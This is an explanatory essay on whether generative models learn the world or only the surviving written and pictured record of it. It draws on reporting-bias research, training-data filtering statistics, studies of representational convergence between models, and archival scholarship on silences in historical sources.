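# Do generative models learn the world or the surviving record of it?

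## The question and the terms it needs

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or other material after training on large collections of examples. A large language model trains on text, and a vision-language model trains on images paired with text. People wrote, photographed, kept and published those examples for their own reasons, rather than to provide a fair sample of the world. A model's answer to a question about the world may therefore reflect how things are, or only how people have written about and pictured them. Researchers disagree about which a model learns, and about how much anyone can infer about the world from what people recorded.

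The problem is older than today's models. Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, tried to give a computer common sense by entering general knowledge by hand, as statements from which the program could draw inferences. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) repeats Lenat's report that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its database were. The anecdote comes from a 1999 article in the Austin Chronicle, but the mistake is easy to reconstruct. Every entry could have been correct, and the generalisation fits the entries. The error came from how people were selected for the database, since Napoleon was certain to be included but a farmhand who died in 1850 without leaving a letter had almost no chance.

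Cyc's database was a small piece of the record, which here means everything about the world that somebody wrote down, pictured or measured, that still survives, and that could reach a training set.

### How an event drops out of the record

At an ordinary wedding in a small town in 1985, the guests don't notice most of what happens, such as their own breathing or the chairs holding their weight. They write down very little of what they do notice. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to people leaving out what a listener can take for granted, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a maxim of conversation, and dwelling on what they find interesting. The resulting gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them is called reporting bias. Web text, for instance, mentions murdering more often than breathing. Guests are also selective in their photographs. They take pictures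 of the couple and not of the dishwashers, then write captions for friends who already know the occasion. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example of "at the game today!", a far likelier caption than one that counts the people in the picture and says where they stand.

The letters and photographs then have to survive, and older material usually doesn't. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), a study of medieval chant, starts from the fact that most of the sources no longer exist. Scholars can at best estimate how much is missing, using methods that ecologists developed for counting species nobody has yet seen. Some of the loss is due to chance. Archivists call an absence an archival silence when it results from who made, kept, described or withheld the documents.

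If the wedding album does survive, somebody must scan it and put it online, and software must be able to find and read it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, gives unusually full counts for these later stages. The project's crawler for academic PDFs, which followed websites' instructions to automated visitors and did not go past paywalls, gathered 238 million documents. The developers then dropped, among others, files that were in other languages, had too much spam, contained sensitive personal details or had pages the text-reading software could not handle, which left 108 million.

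An image also needs accompanying text to form a training pair. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a large public dataset of such pairs that includes only images with alt text, the description a web page's maker can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that many websites do not supply alt text properly. The compilers of these datasets also lose every pair whose image fails to download.

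The collected data is then filtered. The web portion of *Olmo 3* began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rules against spam, odd lengths, internal repetition and languages other than English cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a pipeline for a German model that kept 0.08% of the 2.3 billion documents in one Common Crawl release. Most of that drop came from the choice of language, but fewer than one in ten of the 19.2 million documents that passed the language filter also passed the other filters. *LAION-5B* used an existing model, CLIP, to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded around 90% of 50 billion pairs on that basis. CLIP had learned from captioned images, so a pair was presumably more likely to be kept if its caption resembled those already in circulation.

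Raw counts like these overstate how much content is lost, because much of the web is copies and junk, but they also understate how much developers edit the record. Two thirds of the filtered documents in *Olmo 3* were exact copies of others, and removing copies also removes any trace of how often people repeated something. The developers then weighted the surviving pages. They gave science and software a larger share than they have on the web, and they scored pages for quality with a classifier whose examples of good text were mostly explanations and chatbot conversations. A page of captions from a 1985 wedding would probably score low. One schedule they show drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes each of the top 5% seven times.

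### The recording rate

The recording rate of a kind of event or object is the probability that one ends up in the record, given that it happens or exists. It is the product of the probabilities that it passes each stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. If there are six stages and the chance of passing each is one in ten, one event in a million is recorded.

Write $p_i$ for the share of kind $i$ in the world, $r_i$ for its recording rate and $q_i$ for its share of the record. Then

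$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, r_i}{\sum_j p_j\, r_j}$$

A thing's share of the record is proportional to its share of the world times its recording rate. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 50% of the green ones but only 1% of the yellow ones, because readers already assume bananas are yellow.

| Colour | Share of bananas | Chance that a writer mentions the colour | Product | Share of colour mentions |
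|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 90% | 1% | 0.009 | about 15% |
| Green | 10% | 50% | 0.050 | about 85% |

A reader who took the text at face value would think that most bananas are green. Real text is skewed the same way. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of scanned books, making it about 81% of the combined uses of the two phrases. Some of those green bananas may be a cooking ingredient rather than unripe fruit, so the figure does not measure the recording rates themselves.

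The distinction between what is there and what people mention comes from work on image captions. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) wrote the chance that a person mentions a concept when describing a picture as the chance that the concept is present times the chance that the person mentions it if it is present, plus a matching term for mentions of absent concepts. The banana formula leaves out that last term, but a fuller account of the record would need it because text contains errors, fiction and figures of speech. Gordon and Van Durme report that a program for extracting general knowledge from text derived the claim that pigs may fly from the idiom "when pigs fly".

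Only the ratios between recording rates matter in the formula. If writers mentioned every colour half as often, the record would shrink but its shares would stay the same. Dividing each share of the record by its recording rate, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, recovers the original 90% and 10%. This fails for any colour with a recording rate of zero, because the record never mentions it. It also requires knowing the rates, since a world in which 85% of bananas really are green and writers mention every colour equally often would leave the same colour counts. Telling the two worlds apart requires either further clues in the text or an independent measurement, meaning a measurement of the world that doesn't rely on the record being judged. Paik and colleagues obtained one by asking people how often they see each of 521 common objects in each of eleven colours.

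### Gaps at random and gaps that depend on what is missing

If a fire burns one in ten of an archive's boxes, whatever they contain, the recording rate of every kind of document falls by the same factor. Each kind's share of what remains therefore still matches, on average, its share before the fire. Estimates of those shares become less precise, but a larger archive makes up for that. Random loss is more likely to erase rare things entirely. If each event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving in the record, a kind of event that happened only ten times has a 99% chance of leaving no trace.

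Now suppose that a clerk never opened a file on anyone who owned no land. The gap then depends on what is missing, and more files from the same clerk only make the wrong answer more precise. Misra and colleagues make this distinction between noise at random and noise that depends on the data, and they put captions in the second category because people omit some things much more readily than others. Kamath and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not help by themselves, since the human habits behind the omissions stay the same however much the model, its training data and the computation used to train it grow.

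Filters can also open gaps like this. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found African American Language often underrepresented in open training corpora, and cites earlier evidence that one widely used blocklist removes it disproportionately. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These are not removal rates for all such sentences, and a list of slurs caught a slightly higher share of the flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people. But two annotators who read a sample of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them, so much of the gap does not come from harmful content.

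### What training fits

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the training text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text.

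In one context in the banana world, the text might continue with "green" 85% of the time and "yellow" 15%. A model that predicts those shares gets an average penalty of about 0.42, while one that predicts the true shares of bananas, 10% green and 90% yellow, gets about 1.97. In that context, training therefore pushes the model's predictions away from the true shares and towards the shares in the record.

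Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this first phase of training as density estimation, the statistical task of approximating the distribution that a sample came from. They add that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so any real model has to fill in between its examples, and the penalty alone does not determine how. They also argue that sparse records cause errors even when they are not skewed. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong, even if the text gives every one correctly. Developers then refine the model in a second phase, which can move its answers away from the raw text.

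Training on images and captions follows the same logic. Some models learn to produce the caption token by token, with the picture as additional context. Others, such as CLIP, turn every picture and caption into a list of numbers and adjust these until each picture lies closer to its own caption than to the captions of other pictures. Both designs treat what the caption writer chose to write as correct. Misra and colleagues observed that a classifier trained directly on such labels learns to mimic the annotators' reporting bias. It predicts whether a person would describe bananas as "yellow", rather than whether the bananas are yellow.

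The probabilities depend on context, so none of this proves that a model has learned that bananas are green. In the same text, "a ripe banana is" may well be followed by "yellow". A model that fits the record closely could have learned the right answer but give it only after certain wordings.

### What "learning the world" can mean

Sometimes "learn the world" means that a model has learned true facts and frequencies, such as that bananas are mostly yellow and that most people born before 1900 were obscure. This sense is the easiest to check, wherever an independent measurement exists.

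It can also mean that the model has the right underlying structure, which people call a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a precise definition". One common usage, which the survey *World Models* (2026) follows, reserves it for a system that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. This report uses the term more broadly, for an internal representation whose states and rules match those of the domain the data came from, and not only the surface patterns of the data.

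*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this into conditions that an experimenter can check. It separates the world from the data and links them with an "observation function", which includes all the stages of loss. It defines a network as containing a world model if a simple function, called a probe, can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. To exclude trivial cases, the paper also asks whether an equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input data or the network's output, and whether the representation affects what the network produces. Its example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of the network's artificial neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and when researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network generated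 positive or negative text.

The example also shows why the choice of world matters. The neuron models the mood of people who wrote reviews, which may or may not reflect the mood of customers who never wrote one. The definition lets the experimenter choose either group as the world.

The third meaning is correct behaviour in cases nobody recorded, such as a sound guess about the life of a blacksmith who appears in no document. A system can satisfy one of the three meanings without satisfying another. Li and colleagues point out that a program could use a lookup table to predict every board position in tic-tac-toe with perfect accuracy, without having anything worth calling a model of the game. A system might also represent how bananas ripen from green to yellow but be badly wrong about how many in a shop are green.

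There are three positions on whether generative models learn the world or only the record of it. The first is that a model with enough data and capacity comes to represent the world behind the record, because the processes that generated the text are the best guide to predicting it. The second is that a model represents only the record, however fluent its output, because training fits it to nothing else. The third falls between these: the record's distortions are regular enough that a model, or someone studying the model, can infer part of the world from the record, given some knowledge of how the distortions arose.

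## The case that models learn the world

Training scores a model only on how well it predicts what people wrote, so anyone who thinks it learns about the world has to explain how. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known explanation in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a system trained to predict human text might match people but not surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well requires that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

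### Predicting text by modelling its causes

Text has patterns because the people who write it have thoughts, feelings and habits, and because the world they write about has patterns too. A model can't store every sentence it will have to predict, so it has to compress these patterns. The most compact description of a pattern is often a description of its cause, so training that keeps reducing prediction errors should push a model towards representing the causes.

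Addition is a simple example. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a model could in principle memorise them all. The method children learn at school needs only a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it also works on longer sums that nobody has written down. This method predicts text better than memorising does, and it is also a correct account of addition. Experiments on networks trained only on lists of game moves, such as Othello-GPT, look for the same kind of compact solution inside the network.

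Sutskever took the argument further, saying that if a model has learned how people's characteristics shape what they do, one can ask it what somebody with unusual insight would do, even if no such person exists. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that models generalise much worse than people do. That weakens the case that models can extrapolate to an imaginary person with unusual insight more than the case that they can model ordinary writers.

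The argument has a gap because "the underlying reality" behind a text includes the writer as well as the thing described. The words "green banana" come from a banana and a writer who thinks its colour worth mentioning. A good predictor has to capture their combined effect, but it needn't separate the two. And if a fact never affects what anyone writes, training never penalises a model for getting it wrong. So the argument is strong for things like arithmetic or grief, which affect a great deal of text, and weak for the number of chairs at a wedding.

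### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If models learn the world, models trained on different kinds of data should come to resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and large networks trained on either converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both.

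To test this, they needed a way to compare a vision model with a language model. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. The numbers mean different things in different models, but one can still compare which inputs end up close together. Huh and colleagues took Wikipedia images with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image they found its ten nearest neighbours among the other images, did the same for its caption among the other captions, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. With $n$ pairs and $k$ neighbours, the score is

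$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs and ten neighbours for each, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to align better with vision models, and more detailed captions also raised the score. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

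They offer several reasons to expect convergence. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions open to it, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world made up of separate events. In that world every event produces exactly one observation in each medium, and every observation identifies its event. Two events then occur together equally often in pictures and in text. For certain learning methods, the similarity that a model assigns to a pair of events approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

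$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. Since it is the same in both media, the two models learn the same similarities.

The proof assumes that every event is recorded, so it avoids the problem of recording rates. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when observations lose information, and suggest that what the two media share would then limit their alignment. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases of their data less and reflect them more accurately. That would be an improvement, but a model that accurately reflected a skewed record would still be wrong about the world. A newer theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) has a similar condition. If two media show the same world, and each training pair shows the same state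 of it, the learned solutions are identical except for a rotation.

Colour gives the hypothesis better support because the results can be compared with an independent measurement. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how colours occur together in images, and another from language models. Both roughly matched a standard colour space based on human perception. So text can carry the right structure for colour, at least for how similar colours are to each other.

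### How well the convergence holds up

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several similarity scores rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image to see what scores chance would produce. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the representations, but the models' nearest neighbours still matched to a significant degree.

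That agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the ten-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more candidates available, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the researchers let the neighbourhoods grow to 1% of the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

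Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. The trend did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, where alignment with vision levelled off, but it partly continued on benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found a different kind of evidence that models learn the world. For each word, they computed the change to a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a single rotation to map these changes from one model to another, using 1,446 words that did not include the ones they meant to test. With this rotation, they took the difference between the changes for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model and applied it to a vision-language model processing a photograph of a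 dog. The second model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

That model had trained on images with text, so the researchers repeated the test on image classifiers that had never seen text. A word's rotated vector raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. This result is hard to dismiss as an accident of counting neighbours, because the vector changes what the classifier does. But the distinction between elephants and dogs is coarse, and people had chosen the classifiers' 1,000 categories.

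### Agreement from a shared record

Even if the agreement is real, the world may not be its source. People photograph many of the same things they write about. The album from the 1985 wedding and the guests' letters both include the couple and leave out the dishwashers. A model trained on the album and a model trained on the letters would agree about weddings, partly because both sources omit the dishwashers. Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement they found as "expected from overlapping internet data".

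Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models align but use dragons to show that this needn't reveal anything fundamental about reality. A language model places the word for dragon near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese, and image models place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement comes from what people write and draw.

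*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that correlations of this kind can't settle what a representation is about. Every dog in the data is one that somebody thought worth photographing, so correlations can't show whether an internal state represents dogs or only dogs that somebody thought worth photographing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity among trained language models to shared architecture and shared data. It found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864 out of 1) than trained ones (0.612). Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be inflated, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

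The shared record can't explain all the agreement between models, though. Where texts and pictures are skewed in different directions, the models can't agree by copying a common distortion. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, for example, but photographs of fruit bowls presumably don't show more green ones. A fairer test would use data that doesn't depend on what people find worth describing. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes astronomy, where different instruments observe the same galaxies and physics provides an outside reference. Telescopes miss more faint galaxies than bright ones, but astronomers can estimate how many they miss. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), a re-test on the same data, names a remaining difficulty in its title. Two models could arrange galaxies in the same way without representing what makes the galaxies look as they do.

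### Models that beat their sources

Patel questioned whether an imitator can ever do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling, a way of choosing among a model's predictions, can produce this result.

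A chess model of this kind gives each possible move a probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves with those probabilities. At a lower temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the most likely move even more likely to be picked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every player finds the best move in a certain position 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. By comparison, 90% of bananas in the earlier example are yellow, but yellow makes up only 15% of colour mentions.

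| Temperature | Chance of the best chess move | Chance of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.1% |

The chess model is far better than any of the players it learned from because those players make different mistakes. They choose the good move more often than any single bad one, so favouring the most likely move works like a majority vote. The banana writers all leave out the same thing, so favouring the most likely output makes the omission worse. Even in chess, if no player had ever tried the best move and the model had learned to give it a probability of zero, that probability would stay at zero at every temperature.

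Chess is also unusual in how completely people record it. A transcript includes every move of the game, even the boring ones.

### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

A model that has learned only the record should be poor at predicting results that aren't in it. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues tested this with social science experiments, in a study described by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. They collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants in the United States. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked how those people would answer. They used the difference between the simulated answers under different conditions as the predicted effect.

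GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experiments' real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised those results. It may have seen many similar experiments, but so have human experts, and people usually take the experts' successful forecasts as evidence that they know something about human behaviour.

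The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating how much they would shift opinion.

Published research has a similar flaw. Journals favour striking results, so published effects tend to be larger than those found in later replications, and a model could learn this exaggeration from them. But nobody has shown that this caused the doubling, and there is at least one other possible cause. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A model that exaggerates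 in this way might also overstate how much a message affects people, even if it had learned from unbiased journals.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the earlier GPT-3.5. This fits the view that better models learn more of what lies behind their data, though it is only one experiment.

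*The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Effect sizes were distorted in this study too. Interactions are a harder test of whether a model has learned how people work, because a model can often predict a main effect from a rough idea of which message sounds persuasive.

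Data from earlier experiments can help models predict behaviour in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies the models had not seen. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) describes AI agents built from human data on a few "seed" games. In a random sample of 1,500 other games, these agents predicted human play better than game theory's equilibria did, and better than agents built without the seed-game data. Both results are evidence that models can generalise beyond recorded cases. They also suggest that measurements of human behaviour can supply useful information missing from ordinary training text.

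### Acting and checking

A model can learn from the results of its own actions as well as from what people have written. Many AI systems now run programs, operate software and observe the results. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will come to learn mainly from such experience. In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, something scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

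A system that acts in the world can gather information that human writers leave out or get wrong. A robot that photographs every banana in a shop will find that most are yellow, even if people rarely mention the color. A program that runs a piece of code learns what the code does, even if the manual is wrong.

How far reinforcement learning gets away from the record depends on where the scores come from. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever told Patel that AI systems already generated most of the data for reinforcement learning. But the reward function, which did the scoring, had learned from human feedback. If the people giving feedback prefer answers that sound like what they have read, the scores reintroduce the record's distortions.

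Mathematics largely avoids this problem. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on whether mathematicians believe the theorem or have written about it. When an AI system proves a conjecture that had been open, it can't have copied the proof from its training data, and a checker can confirm the proof without consulting that data. The system may still have learned its definitions and techniques from human work, and somebody has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

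Few other questions have a checker like that. A laboratory can test a claim about a chemical reaction, but the test takes time and materials, and the instruments can be wrong. The evidence needed to test a claim about the past may not exist. If a clerk in 1850 never opened a file on a landless farmhand, no experiment today can recover what the file would have contained.

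## The case that models learn the record

Archivists and historians studied gaps like the farmhand's missing file long before language models existed. They ask who had the means to make a document, who decided to keep it, and who later thought to look for it. Researchers who doubt that models learn the world take much of their argument from this work.

### How silences enter history

The most influential account is *Silencing the Past* (1995) by Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist. It names four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when a society decides which stories matter. The farmhand could drop out at any of them. The clerk may never open a file on him. If the clerk does, an archivist may throw it away fifty years later to save shelf space, or keep it under the landlord's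 name, where nobody looking for farmhands will find it. And if a historian does find it and writes a good article, textbook writers may still leave the farmhand out.

Trouillot argues that "not all silences are equal", because each kind needs a different remedy. One chapter of his book tells the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and whom historians had forgotten. The sources were poor, but they contained the evidence he needed, and he only had to rearrange it.

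In August 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony, began the revolt that led to Haiti's independence in 1804. In *An Unthinkable History*, a later chapter of the book, Trouillot quotes a colonist, La Barre, who had assured his wife in 1790 that a revolt was impossible. "We sleep with doors and windows wide open," he wrote. When news of the revolt reached France, Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a founding member of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the French assembly that it had to be false. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not have come together so fast, and that slaves could not have conceived of a rebellion on their own.

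Planters wrote about resistance but treated each case separately. In their accounts, one slave ran away because his master mistreated him, another ran away because he was hungry, and a third poisoned her mistress out of jealousy. Trouillot observes that even if each explanation were true, all of them together would do little to explain why such cases kept happening. Cyc's entries on people born before 1900 were misleading in the same way.

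Some French writers did raise the idea of a slave revolution. Louis-Sébastien Mercier included an avenger of the New World in a utopian novel in 1771, and Raynal and Diderot asked in a famous history of the colonies when a black Spartacus would appear. Trouillot reads these passages as warnings to Europeans rather than as predictions. A language model trained on what the French published before the summer of 1791 would have had the idea in its training data, but it would have fitted that text best by treating a successful revolution as very unlikely.

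Trouillot still criticises theorists who treat history as one fiction among others, as well as historians who think the record simply reveals the past. He asks how the winners won in the first place if history is merely the story they tell. Buildings, bodies, censuses and diaries limit what anyone can plausibly claim about the past.

### The archive as a sliver

The South African archivist Verne Harris argues in *Claiming Less, Delivering More* that even if South Africa kept every document produced there, the collection would offer only a sliver of a window into the country's experience. Officials destroy or lose many of the documents, and archivists select from what remains, so researchers end up with "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". In 1997, when Harris was writing, the National Archives aimed to keep 5% of public records.

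These losses are selective, because archivists choose what to keep and officials have their own reasons for destroying records. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights violations under apartheid, reported that National Intelligence Service headquarters destroyed an estimated 44 tons of paper and microfilm over six to eight months in 1993. Harris, who helped investigate the wider destruction, describes it in *Seeing (in) Blindness* as an effort to keep information from a future democratic government. The surviving files are therefore a poor guide to what the missing ones contained.

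Harris sees archivists' main task as providing context, such as who wrote a file, what the writer wanted to hide and which related papers ended up elsewhere. A historian who knows these things can read a misleading file critically. Developers, however, tend to give language models the text of a document with little or no account of how it came to exist.

### Silences that people choose

The Society of American Archivists defines an archival silence as a gap that results from the "unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". One writer quoted in its dictionary entry lists, among the causes, communities choosing to withhold their collections. A gap that a community has chosen is not a defect, and an outsider who fills it may do harm.

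Opponents of apartheid had good reasons to leave gaps in the record. In 1988 the Pretoria branch of the Black Sash, an anti-apartheid women's organisation, destroyed its own records after the authorities detained one of its members. Harris used to describe the struggle as one of remembering against forgetting, but he later wrote that the movement also had its "secrets" and "blindspots".

Some communities now make similar choices about training data. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a licence from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, that keeps its language model and training data under Māori control. Another set of licences lets African language communities decide how others may share their data. Fan fiction writers publish on the open web but expect only other fans to read their stories.

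*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) notes that women in the United Arab Emirates face social stigma if they photograph their faces, so they are underrepresented in photographs. Some of these women presumably prefer not to appear in pictures, while others would like to. We can't tell the two groups apart by counting the missing photographs, and a developer who simply collected more faces would be ignoring the difference between them.

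### From archives to training data

Jo and Gebru brought archival scholarship into machine learning. They place ways of collecting data on a scale of supervision, from the "wild west" of crawling whatever is online to the curated archive, with a written mission and trained staff who judge what to add. Supervision doesn't guarantee a fair collection, since archives only began recording the lives of ordinary people in earnest with the social history of the 1960s. But because an archive's mission statement defines what it is trying to collect, others can point out what is missing.

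Jo and Gebru also distinguish two kinds of bias that exist before anyone collects a dataset. Historical bias is real inequality that the data reflects, such as the lack of women presidents in many countries. Representational bias is a difference between the true distribution and what is available digitally. Their examples include the files that Gestapo officers burned at the end of the Second World War.

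A model that has learned that most presidents were men has learned a fact about the world, however unfair that world was. But if a model underestimates what the Gestapo did because the files burned, it has learned a fact about the record instead. Stereotypes of Asian people in old books are harder to classify. Jo and Gebru count them as historical bias, but they are evidence of what the writers believed rather than of what Asian people were like.

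Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied this kind of criticism to large language models. They argued that a huge amount of text need not be diverse. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. They also made the more radical claim that a language model stitches together word sequences according to how they tend to combine, without any reference to meaning. The two arguments are independent, because a model could understand a skewed collection or fail to understand a fair one.

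Klein and colleagues hold that generative AI can never be representative. They argue that neither "de-biasing" the data nor modelling can remove the silences in historical sources, because the silences come from unequal power. They advise developers to stop looking for a representative dataset and to document whose perspectives a dataset contains.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a related view from social science in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises what many buyers and sellers know but discards most of the detail. On this view, a language model is a new way of summarising and reorganising what people have written, not an agent that finds things out for itself.

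This comparison supports the second position less than it may seem to. The price of wheat summarizes human activity, but it also carries information about rain. If a drought ruins the harvest, the price rises, and a buyer in another country who has heard nothing about the weather can still guess that something has gone wrong.

### The premise about traces

These arguments support the conclusion that models are unreliable about things people seldom recorded, and that more text from the same sources won't fix this. To reach the stronger conclusion that a model can represent only what somebody recorded, one must also assume that whatever went unrecorded left no usable trace in what people did record.

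Probability theory makes the premise precise. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two possible states of the unrecorded part of the world, and let $R$ be the record. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them for someone who has read the record:

$$\frac{P(u_1\mid R)}{P(u_2\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid u_1)}{P(R\mid u_2)}\times\frac{P(u_1)}{P(u_2)}$$

The record is useless for telling $u_1$ from $u_2$ only if it is equally probable under both. In that case, the first fraction on the right equals one, and the reader's odds do not change.

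Planters in Saint-Domingue like La Barre would perhaps have sent home the same reassuring letters whether slaves resisted often or seldom, so the letters hardly change the odds. But Trouillot also mentions a mass of laws, advice and other measures against the resistance that planters denied. Colonists would have had much less reason to produce these in a quiet colony. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the laws were ten times as probable if resistance was common as if it was rare. A reader who began with even odds should then end up with odds of ten to one that resistance was common.

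Omissions in catalogues can be even easier to see. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) studied about 10,000 wills of people who worked for the Dutch East India Company. The nineteenth-century archivists' index to the wills named only the European men, even where a husband and wife had made a will together. The wills mention many other people, including local women and enslaved people, as beneficiaries, creditors, debtors or property. The Dutch National Archives scanned the wills and used software to read the handwriting. Luthra and colleagues then labelled more than 68,000 references to people, places and other items to train programs to find the rest.

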